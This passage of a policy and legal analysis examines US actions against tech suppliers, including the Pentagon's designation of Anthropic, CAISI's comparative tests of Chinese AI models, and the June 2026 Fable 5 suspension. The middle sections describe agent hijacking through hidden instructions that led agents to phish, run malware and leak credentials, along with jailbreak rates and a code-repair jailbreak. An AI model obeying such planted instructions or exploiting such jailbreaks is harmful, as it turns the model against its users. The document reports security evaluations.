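Contreras also rejected the Pentagon's reading of "affiliated with" in the law, which covered companies affiliated with the Chinese military or government. The Pentagon had used dictionaries to define the term loosely enough to include companies with a "common purpose" or "shared characteristics". He chose a narrower definition based on common ownership or control, relying partly on how other laws and regulations used the word and partly on the words around it in the statute. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit majority faced a similar choice over the word "manipulate" and took the broad sense.

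In a similar ruling on August 7, 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the same trial court blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of the drug-services company WuXi AppTec under Section 1260H, a newer law on Chinese military companies. He found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, according to Ropes & Gray (2026).

The Pentagon had more evidence against Hesai, a Shanghai company that makes lidar sensors, which use light to measure distances and help cars drive themselves. It listed Hesai under Section 1260H in January 2024, and Hesai sued. On October 15 the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately made a new one with more evidence. The government's lawyers had concluded that they could not win the case with the first listing, according to a Financial Times report relayed by WTTL's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*.

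The second listing described Hesai as a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base" (Export Compliance Daily, *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company*, 2025). Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian companies serve its armed forces. The trial judge upheld the listing in July 2025. According to EVMagz, he relied on the military uses of lidar and on Hesai's cooperation with Chinese agencies. *Judges Scrutinize DOD's Claim Of Hesai's China Military Ties* (Foretek, 2026) reported that appeal judges pressed the government at a March 2026 hearing on how it had linked the company to the military.

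They never had to settle that question. On August 18 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai because the Pentagon had not shown it the unclassified evidence or let it reply before making the second listing final. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, wrote for the court that national security does not by itself justify skipping those steps. The government must explain why warning the company early would do harm in each case. The Pentagon had suggested that a company might use the time to hide its ties to a foreign government, but Hesai was publicly traded and already knew that the Pentagon was investigating it.

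The government also argued that a hearing would have made no difference. Garcia answered that the court could not presume this, because nobody knew what Hesai would have said about evidence it had not seen. Judge Lin drew on the ruling nine days later.

A different panel of the same court was more lenient about the lack of advance notice in Anthropic's case. Hegseth's claim of wartime urgency and Anthropic's openly admitting that it trains restrictions into Claude could explain the difference. But Anthropic, like Hesai, already knew what the Pentagon was considering. It is odd for a Chinese sensor maker to have a firmer right to reply beforehand than an American company with a Top Secret clearance. Since panels are supposed to follow the court's earlier decisions, the contrast gives the full court a reason to review the two rulings together.

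Hesai won on notice, but the court left the label in place when it sent the case back to the Pentagon, which had already listed the company again in June. Four days before the Hesai ruling, the same court had ordered the lower court to reconsider the listing of the drone maker DJI. Caixin's *U.S. Appeals Court Orders Review of Pentagon’s DJI Designation* (2026) called that order a procedural victory for DJI.

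### An order without reasons

The first public exclusion order under FASCSA was against Acronis, which sells cybersecurity and data protection software, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). The Director of National Intelligence barred Acronis products from the intelligence agencies and from systems that hold especially sensitive intelligence, and required agencies to remove any they already had.

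Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) says the order was published on September 18, 2025 and had been in force since July 11. Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) gives the publication date as September 15 and adds that the General Services Administration then removed Acronis products from its own offerings. The exclusion has no end date.

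The order gives no reason for the exclusion, as the National Law Review noted. Under the rules, a case can start with a referral from a member of the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a request from another government body, or credible information from a private party, so outsiders cannot tell who raised the concern. Officials may have had strong secret evidence. But an assessor who sees only the order cannot tell whether the problem was ownership, a software flaw or an incident, and should not treat the label as evidence for any of them.

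The order against Acronis also followed a different procedure from Hegseth's. The council recommends such orders, and the defense secretary, the homeland security secretary or the Director of National Intelligence issues them. Hegseth acted under Section 4713, which does not require the council's involvement.

### The evidence side by side

| Company and label | Alleged danger | Kind of evidence | What the government made public | Company's chance to reply | Result in court |
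|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, removal order, 2017 | Russia could steal data or plant code through antivirus software | State ties, legal duties, deep access to computers; no proven incident | Detailed reasons; some evidence secret | After the order, before removal had to begin | Congress's later ban upheld; evidence for the order not reviewed |
| Huawei, FCC designation, 2020 | China could spy through network equipment | State ties, legal duties, technical flaws | Long public order; some evidence secret | Before the final label, then an appeal | FCC rule and Congress's ban upheld; challenge to the provisional label premature |
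| ZTE, FCC designation, 2020 | Same as Huawei | Same, plus embargo violations and obstruction of justice | Long public order; some evidence secret | Before the final label; ZTE answered only in part | Not a party to Huawei's case |
| Xiaomi, military company list, 2021 | Ties to the Chinese military | An award and investment plans | Nothing until it sued, then a two-page memo | None | Label blocked by preliminary injunction |
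| Hesai, military company list, 2024 | Contributing to China's defense industry | Military uses of lidar; cooperation with state agencies | Evidence shown only after the decision | None before the second listing | Evidence upheld at trial; appeals court faulted the lack of notice but kept the label |
| Acronis, FASCSA order, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | The order, without reasons | Not public | None reported |
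| Anthropic, two designations, 2026 | Tampering with Claude, or refusals trained into it | The company's conduct and design choices; no foreign control | Four-page memo, disclosed after it sued | Only afterwards | One designation struck down, one upheld |

The government has done best in court when defending a ban imposed by Congress or a general rule that an agency wrote after inviting comments. It has done worse when a judge examined the file behind a Pentagon decision about a single company, even a Chinese one. Several of those cases were preliminary or were decided on procedure, and companies with strong complaints are more likely to sue. But they do not support the idea that judges will accept whatever the Pentagon says about national security.

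### Trade and political aims

Some of these labels may also have served trade or political purposes, and the evidence for this is best in Xiaomi's case. Congress gave the Pentagon the power to list companies in 1998, but the department didn't use it for almost twenty years. It then listed 20 companies in June 2020, 15 more by the end of the year, and Xiaomi days before the administration left office. Contreras doubted that a power the government had ignored for so long was critical to national security. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free trade, presented the case as an example of officials abusing the national security rationale.

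The label also had an economic effect. Trump's order said the ban on owning Xiaomi shares was meant to stop Americans from financing the Chinese military, which is a security aim. But the ban would not have protected any government computers, and it would also have weakened a large commercial rival. Xiaomi had raised about a third of its 2020 financing in US capital markets, and its shares lost roughly $10 billion in value in the first month.

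The successor list is broader. In June 2026 the Pentagon added more than twenty parent companies, including well-known carmakers, life sciences firms and consumer brands, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026). Many of them look more like competitors than suppliers who could sabotage a weapon. But Congress wrote the law to reach companies that help China's military with civilian technology, so even officials with no interest in trade would probably produce a long and varied list.

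The objection is weaker for the older labels. Congress warned about Huawei in 2012, long before the tariff disputes of Trump's presidency. Huawei's complaint about political pressure on the FCC is plausible, since members of Congress did write to the FCC's chairman about the company, but lawmakers are entitled to press a regulator about a danger they believe in.

Kaspersky's federal licenses were worth less than $54,000, about 0.03 percent of its American sales, so the ban gave its competitors almost nothing. The ban could still have scared away private customers, but all six intelligence chiefs at a Senate hearing in May 2017 had already said they would not use the company's software on their own computers. The company's only evidence that Congress wanted to punish it was public statements by the senator who sponsored the ban, and Judge Tatel thought they expressed concern for security.

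### What carries over to an American company

The Pentagon can fairly take one principle from the Kaspersky case, that it need not wait for a disaster before acting. Judge Tatel weighed a "not insignificant probability" of a breach against the damage it could do. The same reasoning applies to an American supplier. If Claude could fail in combat because of something its maker had done, the possible damage would be at least as serious as that from a stolen file.

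The cases differ in what makes an attack probable. In Kaspersky's case, the likely attacker was the Russian state, which had a record of attacking American networks, legal power over the company, and access to them through the company's software. The danger would have remained even if Eugene Kaspersky had been completely loyal to his customers. Chinese AI developers, which operate under the same laws as Huawei, fit this pattern far better than Anthropic.

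The case against Anthropic involves no foreign state, so it depends on what the company itself might decide to do. Evidence about its location or its country's laws cannot support that charge, so the Pentagon needed evidence about its intentions. The American government, which had threatened to compel Anthropic, also has more ways to deter the company than to deter a Russian intelligence officer. Prosecutors could charge Anthropic's executives if they sabotaged a military system, and the Pentagon could revoke the company's clearance.

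A foreign state could still act through an American company, for example by getting a spy hired there or having hackers alter a model before delivery. If officials had evidence of this, the Kaspersky reasoning would apply directly, even if the company itself was trustworthy. But spies and hackers have reason to target every leading AI developer, so the Pentagon would need a reason specific to Anthropic to justify excluding it alone.

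The D.C. Circuit majority avoided most of this by finding that the restrictions openly trained into Claude were themselves the manipulation. The foreign cases offer little guidance on that theory, because none of the published reasons for those labels concerned limits a supplier had announced to its customers. The ruling must therefore be justified by the wording of Section 4713, with little support from earlier practice.

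The older cases are more useful on the question of milder measures, where they partly support the Pentagon. Duke explained in 2017 that she had not simply debarred Kaspersky because debarment would have applied only to future contracts, leaving the software on government computers and letting other companies keep selling it to agencies. Tatel agreed, citing the same exemption for off-the-shelf products that weakens Judge Lin's argument about subcontractors. But Duke gave her reasons in writing when she issued the order, and the FCC discussed and rejected narrower versions of its rule, whereas Hegseth only repeated the statutory phrase.

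Tatel also asked whether Congress had singled out one company among equals, because unequal treatment can be a sign of punishment. Kaspersky said other cybersecurity companies did business in Russia too, but it could not name a product as open to exploitation as its own. The experts' warnings had also been about Kaspersky, so the court put it "in a class of its own." The government has a harder time making that claim about Anthropic because it conceded in California that Claude was no less predictable than competing models.

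## How the tests apply to other AI developers

Officials can show that a supplier is unlike its competitors by testing their products side by side. The US government has tested Chinese AI models this way since 2025, and Anthropic's Opus 4 was one of the American models it used for comparison. In June 2026 the government also forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, for a reason unrelated to the Pentagon contract. Both cases involve dangers that are easy to confuse with sabotage, such as weak safeguards and misuse by customers.

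### What the government measured in Chinese models

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model more cost-effective than similar American ones, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own computers.

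On September 30, 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Some were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. Developers can't easily train a model for a test they have never seen.

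Two of the results directly concern security. In agent hijacking, as CAISI defines it, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email or a web page, to turn the agent against its user. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to obey such instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on the user's login credentials. The other result concerned jailbreaking, where a user tries to get around a model's safeguards. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

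CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, and that one American model did similar work for 35 percent less. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." But the tests covered only one company at one point in time, and later tests of Chinese models had different results.

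In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, but cheaper than its closest American match on 5 of 7 benchmarks. CAISI then tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against the model. When CAISI used software to devise new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more of them than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the American closed models. Chinese developers, like others, can evidently make their models less likely to obey hidden instructions.

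GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten CAISI tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw. Safeguards also did not stop Kimi K3, from another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, from attempting attacks in a joint British and American test (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, Kimi K3 got 17 steps into a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no defenders, while the best American models reached 28.5. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

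The gap in hacking ability may have narrowed further since then. In September an American developer found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited this finding in a November joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

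### How far to trust the tests

CAISI belongs to a department whose job includes promoting American industry, and Lutnick announced the 2025 results by saying that "American AI dominates". Chinese commentators distrust the motive behind such findings. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) reprints a magazine's translation of an American think tank's report on Chinese AI, and the editor's introduction argues that the various "security threats" are ultimately a way to lobby the US government to suppress China.

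That suspicion is a reasonable starting point, but the later evaluations make it a less likely explanation for the numbers. CAISI published results that undercut its own department's message, including DeepSeek's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. For V4 Pro, it chose its benchmarks in advance. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

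A better criticism is that CAISI tested the Chinese and American models under different conditions. In the security tests of July 2026, it ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without extra filters, because someone hosting them would use them that way. It tested the American models through their makers' cloud services, with the makers' filters switched on. The comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between the products as they come, but it is less informative about which developer trained its model more carefully. CAISI acknowledged that the Chinese companies' own online services might have given different results.

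Other critics complain that the government publishes too little. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee, wrote to Lutnick in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship. He asked why officials had ousted one of CAISI's leaders after four days and had reportedly blocked some of its reports. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalled that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the department for months. An assessor can put some trust in the numbers CAISI has published, but should not infer anything about a model from a lack of published findings.

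Chinese developers disclose even less. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found published safety results for only 3.6 percent of 857 releases by nine large Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). The firm warned that it had measured disclosure, not whether the companies ran tests. DeepSeek says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks. A buyer who cannot see the results has to repeat the tests or do without them.

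### Poor products and dangerous suppliers

A model that follows instructions in a stranger's email is a bad choice for an agent with access to anything valuable, regardless of who made the model. The measured weaknesses are evidence of careless engineering or less effort on safeguards, but not of a plan to harm customers. The former official's remedy is suitably neutral because it would set testing standards for hijacking, jailbreaks and backdoors that apply to every model, American or foreign, although the official doubts that any current Chinese model would pass.

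The Pentagon could still lawfully keep such a model off its systems. The adversary in Section 3252 need not be the supplier, so the department could exclude a vulnerable model on the ground that a foreign spy might hijack it.

One finding comes closer to sabotage. The Just Security article reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This could be a planted fault with a secret trigger, or a side effect of training the model to avoid certain subjects, which may degrade its other work whenever they come up. The finding justifies a search for the cause, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation before then.

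Chinese law is a more solid reason for concern. Someone who uses DeepSeek's own online service sends every question to a company that the Chinese state can compel to cooperate. Officials saw the same danger in Kaspersky, but with DeepSeek it depends entirely on how the buyer uses the model. If an American company runs the downloaded weights on its own machines, no data goes to China and nobody in Beijing can alter the model, though any bias or hidden behavior from training remains. Banning only the Chinese-hosted service would remove most of the risk from data storage and would be much milder than banning the model.

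An allegation of military ties can mean that the Chinese military uses a company's models, as the American military used Claude, or that it has influence over the company itself. Only the second gives a foreign customer a reason to fear tampering. According to the Center for a New American Security report that Huxiu reprints, leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but energy use and slow responses had kept them from wide deployment. The House committees devoted an annex to Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyberspace force. The Commerce Department had already put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to a company but does not stop Americans from using its models. Evidence against Zhipu does not apply to DeepSeek or Moonshot merely because they are also Chinese.

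On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency also accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The House committees describe fraudulent accounts and proxy networks that concealed who was querying the models. If this is true, it is evidence of dishonesty, and a buyer may weigh it as the FCC weighed ZTE's embargo violations. But the victims were American AI companies, and training a model on stolen answers does not in itself make it more likely to attack its users.

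Much of the rest is commercial rivalry. The House committees found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. They also found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the same price, and recommended building one. Their security argument here is about dependence. They compare the models to Huawei's equipment, which small carriers bought because it was affordable and which Congress later had to spend $5 billion removing. The comparison is partly justified, since Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires larger companies to negotiate a separate agreement before selling access to the model, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. But a company that has already downloaded the weights can keep running them, so the main risk is that it won't be able to get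 the next version.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that Americans often judge Chinese AI by perceived threats instead of test results. Chinese models consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year, while people in Washington kept describing them as about to win. Zhipu's reported progress in hacking is a serious exception, and it also points to a danger that a purchasing ban cannot prevent. Attackers who broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, and keeping DeepSeek off the banks' own computers would not have protected them.

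### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's next dispute with Anthropic was about this kind of danger, that outsiders might misuse a model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, its most powerful model at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected partners. Fable 5 was a version for the general public with added safeguards.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. A supplier can do that to a model it hosts itself. Michael's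 memo had wrongly claimed that Anthropic could do the same to the copies on Pentagon networks.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found the jailbreak. Anthropic said the demonstration had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The government published neither the report nor a reply to these claims.

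Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic on the technical point. More than one hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the order. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said such information is far more valuable to defenders than to attackers.

The government did have a case. The law firm Steptoe reported that in one instance the jailbroken model had also shown how a flaw could be abused, which goes beyond repairing it. Anthropic itself had said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards broadly. Hundreds of millions of people could use the model, and officials could not be sure how much broader a narrow bypass would become. The warning is also more credible because it came from Amazon, a large shareholder in Anthropic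 that had money to lose. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us."

Still, the order was poorly matched to the danger. A rule based on nationality would have cut off foreign engineers at Anthropic and security teams in allied countries while leaving an American criminal's access intact. The Atlantic Council pointed out that export controls normally forbid specific uses, such as developing a weapon, and do not take a whole service offline. A Harvard Law Review blog essay also explored a legal difficulty. A foreign user of Fable 5 receives the model's answers, not the model, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access to something that does not yet exist is not a release under its rules. A separate control on model weights might have helped, but in May 2025 the department had rescinded the rule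 that would have created one.

The department lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 went back only to approved American organizations. Anthropic had built a new safety filter, which CAISI tested, and had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate future releases with the government and report malicious use. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so another developer could not tell which terms had mattered.

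### Retaliation or a new policy

After the events of the spring, some observers assumed that the order was further punishment. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that officials did not really fear the model and were again using the law against a company they disliked. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had worked in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery."

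Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treated this as the answer to whether Anthropic had been singled out, but it is only a partial answer. According to Axios, the administration approved a broad release on July 8. Officials had therefore begun to review the most capable new models regardless of who made them, although OpenAI got a request before its launch and Anthropic got an order days after its own. It is harder to explain why OpenAI's existing GPT-5.5 stayed on the market, if Anthropic was right that it could do the same things.

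Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, has made the fullest argument that these steps amount to licensing. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share new models with the government, and expressly stated that it did not require licensing. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the scheme stopped being voluntary once officials had shown what could happen to a company that did not cooperate. He concedes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same, but he sees little reason to trust this one, given its secrecy and its fight with Anthropic over the supply-chain label.

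The secrecy continued after the models came back. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August without publishing it. When *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) appeared in Lawfare on October 13, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented a developer from sharing a model with other governments. Criticism also came from the president's ally David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI, who warned against departing from a pro-innovation strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

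Licensing explains the June order better than retaliation does, mainly because a competitor soon came under the same pressure. But the secrecy makes it impossible to rule out that officials acted faster against a company they were already fighting in court.

### The order beside the supply-chain label

The two measures against Anthropic came from different departments and answered nearly opposite complaints:

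| | Supply-chain label, March 3 | Export-control order, June 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated danger | Anthropic might tamper with Claude | Users might get past the safeguards on Fable 5 |
| What it covered | All Anthropic products in Pentagon work | Two models |
| Published reasons | Four-page memo, disclosed in court | None |
| What the government wanted | Acceptance of "all lawful uses" | Stronger safeguards, reporting, coordination |
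| Outcome | Section 4713 designation in force in late November | Lifted after 18 days |

In February the Pentagon thought Anthropic restricted its models too much, and in June the Commerce Department thought it had restricted one too little. These positions are compatible if the government wanted unrestricted use for itself and limits on everyone else's, which a state may reasonably want from a technology it regards as a weapon. They are harder to reconcile with the charge that Anthropic is a hostile party, because in June the Commerce Department let Anthropic design the new filter and relied on the company to report misuse and look for its own weaknesses.

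The order also does better than the label on whether the concession sought would reduce the stated danger. A stronger filter reduces the risk of a jailbreak, and CAISI could test whether it worked, whereas the "all lawful uses" clause would have done nothing about sabotage. This is a reason to think officials' stated concern in June was sincere, even though they published less evidence for it than they had for the label.

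Anthropic did not get a hearing before either measure. The Atlantic Council has proposed that before suspending a widely used model, the government should have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. In June, this rule would have required the Commerce Department to write down the Amazon finding so that others could check it. The supply-chain label has no such time limits, and its first annual review is not due until March 2027.

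## How outside analysts have judged the label on Anthropic

According to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the D.C. Circuit accepted friend-of-the-court briefs from fifteen groups that supported Anthropic's challenge to the Section 4713 designation and one that supported the Pentagon. These briefs are written arguments by outsiders to the case. The court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

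The lopsided count is weak evidence of expert opinion, partly because Justice Department lawyers were already arguing the Pentagon's side, so people who agreed with Hegseth had less reason to write. The fifteen groups also did not all reach their judgments independently. In its *Motion of ACT* (2026), ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small software developers, endorsed the arguments of Anthropic and the other filers before adding its own points about compliance.

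The filers, who rarely agree, included former civilian heads of the armed services, retired senior officers, former national security officials, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Cato Institute and a group of Catholic theologians. Leon Panetta, who had run both the Pentagon and the CIA, filed jointly with a security think tank. Lotshaw (2026) reports in *Amici Chide Trump Admin For Calling Anthropic A Security Risk* that several of the groups variously called the label unjustified, unlawful and counterproductive. The former officials know Pentagon procurement and operations, but most no longer have access to its intelligence.

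Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief opposing the label, in their personal capacities. They are more credible because the label could bring business to their employers, which compete with Anthropic. But Google also owns at least 10 percent of Anthropic, and employees who dislike military surveillance may want the same limits at their own companies.

### Arguments from the statute

The most detailed early criticism appeared on March 2, the day before Hegseth signed the designations. In *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) started with the text of Section 3252, which covers sabotage by an "adversary". They argued that an American company in a contract dispute is not an adversary.

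The analysts also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an official claims a vast new power from an existing law. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a power to "regulate" imports did not let the president impose tariffs, and Chief Justice John Roberts treated the lack of any precedent as evidence against the claimed power. Similarly, no American company was known to have received a supply-chain designation before Anthropic.

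They argued that even if the statute covered Anthropic, it lets the secretary control only the Pentagon's own purchases and subcontracts. But Hegseth had forbidden military contractors to do any business with the company. Amazon and Google are military contractors and also supply Anthropic's computing power, so the ban as worded would have cut that off. They also doubted that exclusion was necessary, since Hegseth was letting the military keep using Claude for six months and had threatened days earlier to compel Anthropic to supply it.

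Judge Lin later accepted much of this reasoning about Section 3252. The article's argument about FASCSA is weaker. Endrias and Rozenshtein wrote that the law's history supported the same conclusion, because Congress had been thinking about foreign-controlled companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei. But FASCSA covers "any person", and the D.C. Circuit majority relied on those words.

They also conceded that a supplier that can restrict its product during operations is a "single point of failure" for the military, whatever its intentions. They answered that Congress meant covert hostile acts when it wrote about supply-chain risk. That is a good answer under Section 3252, but under the majority's reading of Section 4713 the concession is nearly enough to lose the case.

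Rozenshtein is a law professor at the University of Minnesota who used to work on national security at the Justice Department, and Endrias was a law student. Rozenshtein filed a brief for Anthropic less than two weeks after the article, so he made his later statements as an advocate.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) makes the narrowest argument for Anthropic. The co-signers, who included Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI policy official, accepted that the Pentagon has "substantial power to mitigate supply-chain risks" and asked the judges to preserve it. But Congress attached conditions to that power, and a court can check whether an official met them without second-guessing any military judgment. The foundation argued that the record did not show Hegseth had met them. If the judges needed more evidence, it said,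 they should order the Pentagon to produce the documents it had when it made the decision, under seal if necessary.

This argument does not depend on the meaning of "manipulate" or on Hegseth's feelings about Anthropic, so a judge who agreed with Katsas about the definition could still accept it. Its weakness is that the conditions are easy to satisfy on paper. An agency head can postpone the notice in an emergency, and Hegseth signed a finding that repeated the statutory words about less intrusive measures. The majority accepted both. Still, the foundation especially emphasized the finding about less intrusive measures, for which the Pentagon's evidence is weakest.

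A group of 149 former federal and state judges argued that there is no national security exception to ordinary judicial review, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that filed their brief. That is correct, but the majority did not claim one. Katsas and Rao reviewed the label and gave Hegseth's judgment a great deal of weight. The former judges are well placed to say how much deference courts should give the government, but they have no special insight into whether Claude would work.

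Other critics focused on motive. Duffy, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that Hegseth's February 27 statement was so broad that it could only be "a power play aimed at destroying the company". The ban on all dealings with Anthropic supports that conclusion, since it is hard to think of a security reason for it. But Duffy goes too far in ruling out other motives, because Hegseth may have wanted to frighten the company into signing. The formal designations were also much narrower than the statement.

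### Companies that use Claude or own part of Anthropic

In a joint brief, TechNet and three other trade associations argued that companies rely on procurement rules when they decide whether to work for the government. If an agency can turn a contract dispute into a security finding and skip the required steps, they wrote, those rules protect no one, and companies will reconsider whether government business is worth the risk.

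The argument is reasonable, but any supplier would like its customer to have fewer ways to drop it. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) lists Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI as members of one of the four associations, the Information Technology Industry Council, which therefore represents both major backers of Anthropic and one of its closest rivals. A company does not necessarily agree with everything its association files, but OpenAI's membership makes it harder to dismiss the brief as a favor to Anthropic.

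ACT gave the most concrete examples of how Claude spreads through other companies' work. In one, a two-person company that sells logistics software to a major defense contractor used Claude Code to write all its testing software. In another, a defense contractor's programmer uses more than 800 free software packages and cannot know which ones were repaired with Claude. ACT said no tool exists to find traces of Claude in software after it has shipped.

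These examples prove less than ACT suggested. The contract rules for the Section 4713 designation cover what a contractor uses in performing its contract. The programmer with 800 packages is probably safe, because other people used Claude to write them. The two-person company's position is less clear, since it used Claude itself on a product it sells for military work. But ACT was writing on March 17, when Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic was still in effect and nobody had explained its limits. A small company without a legal department could reasonably have assumed the ban applied to it.

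ACT's members had a direct interest in stopping the ban because they would have had to pay to replace Claude. ACT also identified a real gap in the Pentagon's explanation, writing that Hegseth's letter only restated the statute and gave no practical example of how Anthropic's products endangered anyone.

Anthropic's investors, who had the most money at stake, disagreed about how to handle the dispute and how much harm the label would do. Fortune (2026) reported on March 5 that some disliked Amodei's hard line, while others were looking for a way to settle. The Pentagon contract was worth about 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, but a broad reading of the label could threaten much more of that revenue.

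### The argument for control by elected officials

The only friend-of-the-court brief supporting the Pentagon came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president. Summarizing the case the day after Judge Lin's ruling, Thayer argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. In his view, a company whose technology is embedded in military systems can influence those decisions if it can withhold or alter the technology or attach conditions to its use. He considered that influence an operational risk even if the company has no wish to sabotage anything, and called this kind of control a "private veto over lawful operations".

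Thayer's argument is better than the one in Michael's memo because it does not require Anthropic to be hostile. Thayer also accepted that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit majority agreed that a supplier can be a risk without bad motives, although it based this on its interpretation of "manipulate" rather than on a theory of democratic accountability.

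Anthropic could hardly object to Thayer's starting point, since Amodei had written that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The claim about influence is only partly true of Claude Gov. Anthropic could attach conditions to the installed model through the contract, but could not withhold or alter it. It could withhold, alter or attach conditions to the next version. The risk is therefore real but mostly concerns future purchases.

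It is harder for Thayer to explain why the risk required the Pentagon to declare Anthropic a security risk. The obvious response to a supplier's unacceptable conditions is to buy from someone else, and no court has said that the Pentagon must keep buying Claude. The best available reason for the label is that contractors would otherwise keep supplying Claude inside their own products, but the Pentagon could have made that argument about subcontracts in March.

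Congress, which is also elected, required the defense secretary to consider milder measures and explain the choice to its committees. Someone who thinks accountable officials should decide therefore has reason to want Hegseth to follow those steps.

Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, read the D.C. Circuit's ruling as confirming that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. That principle is correct, but Judge Lin accepted it too and still ruled against the label. RedState also reported the ruling sympathetically, but noted that Anthropic had let the military use Claude for weapons development and offensive cyber operations. On that account, the "veto" covered only two other kinds of use.

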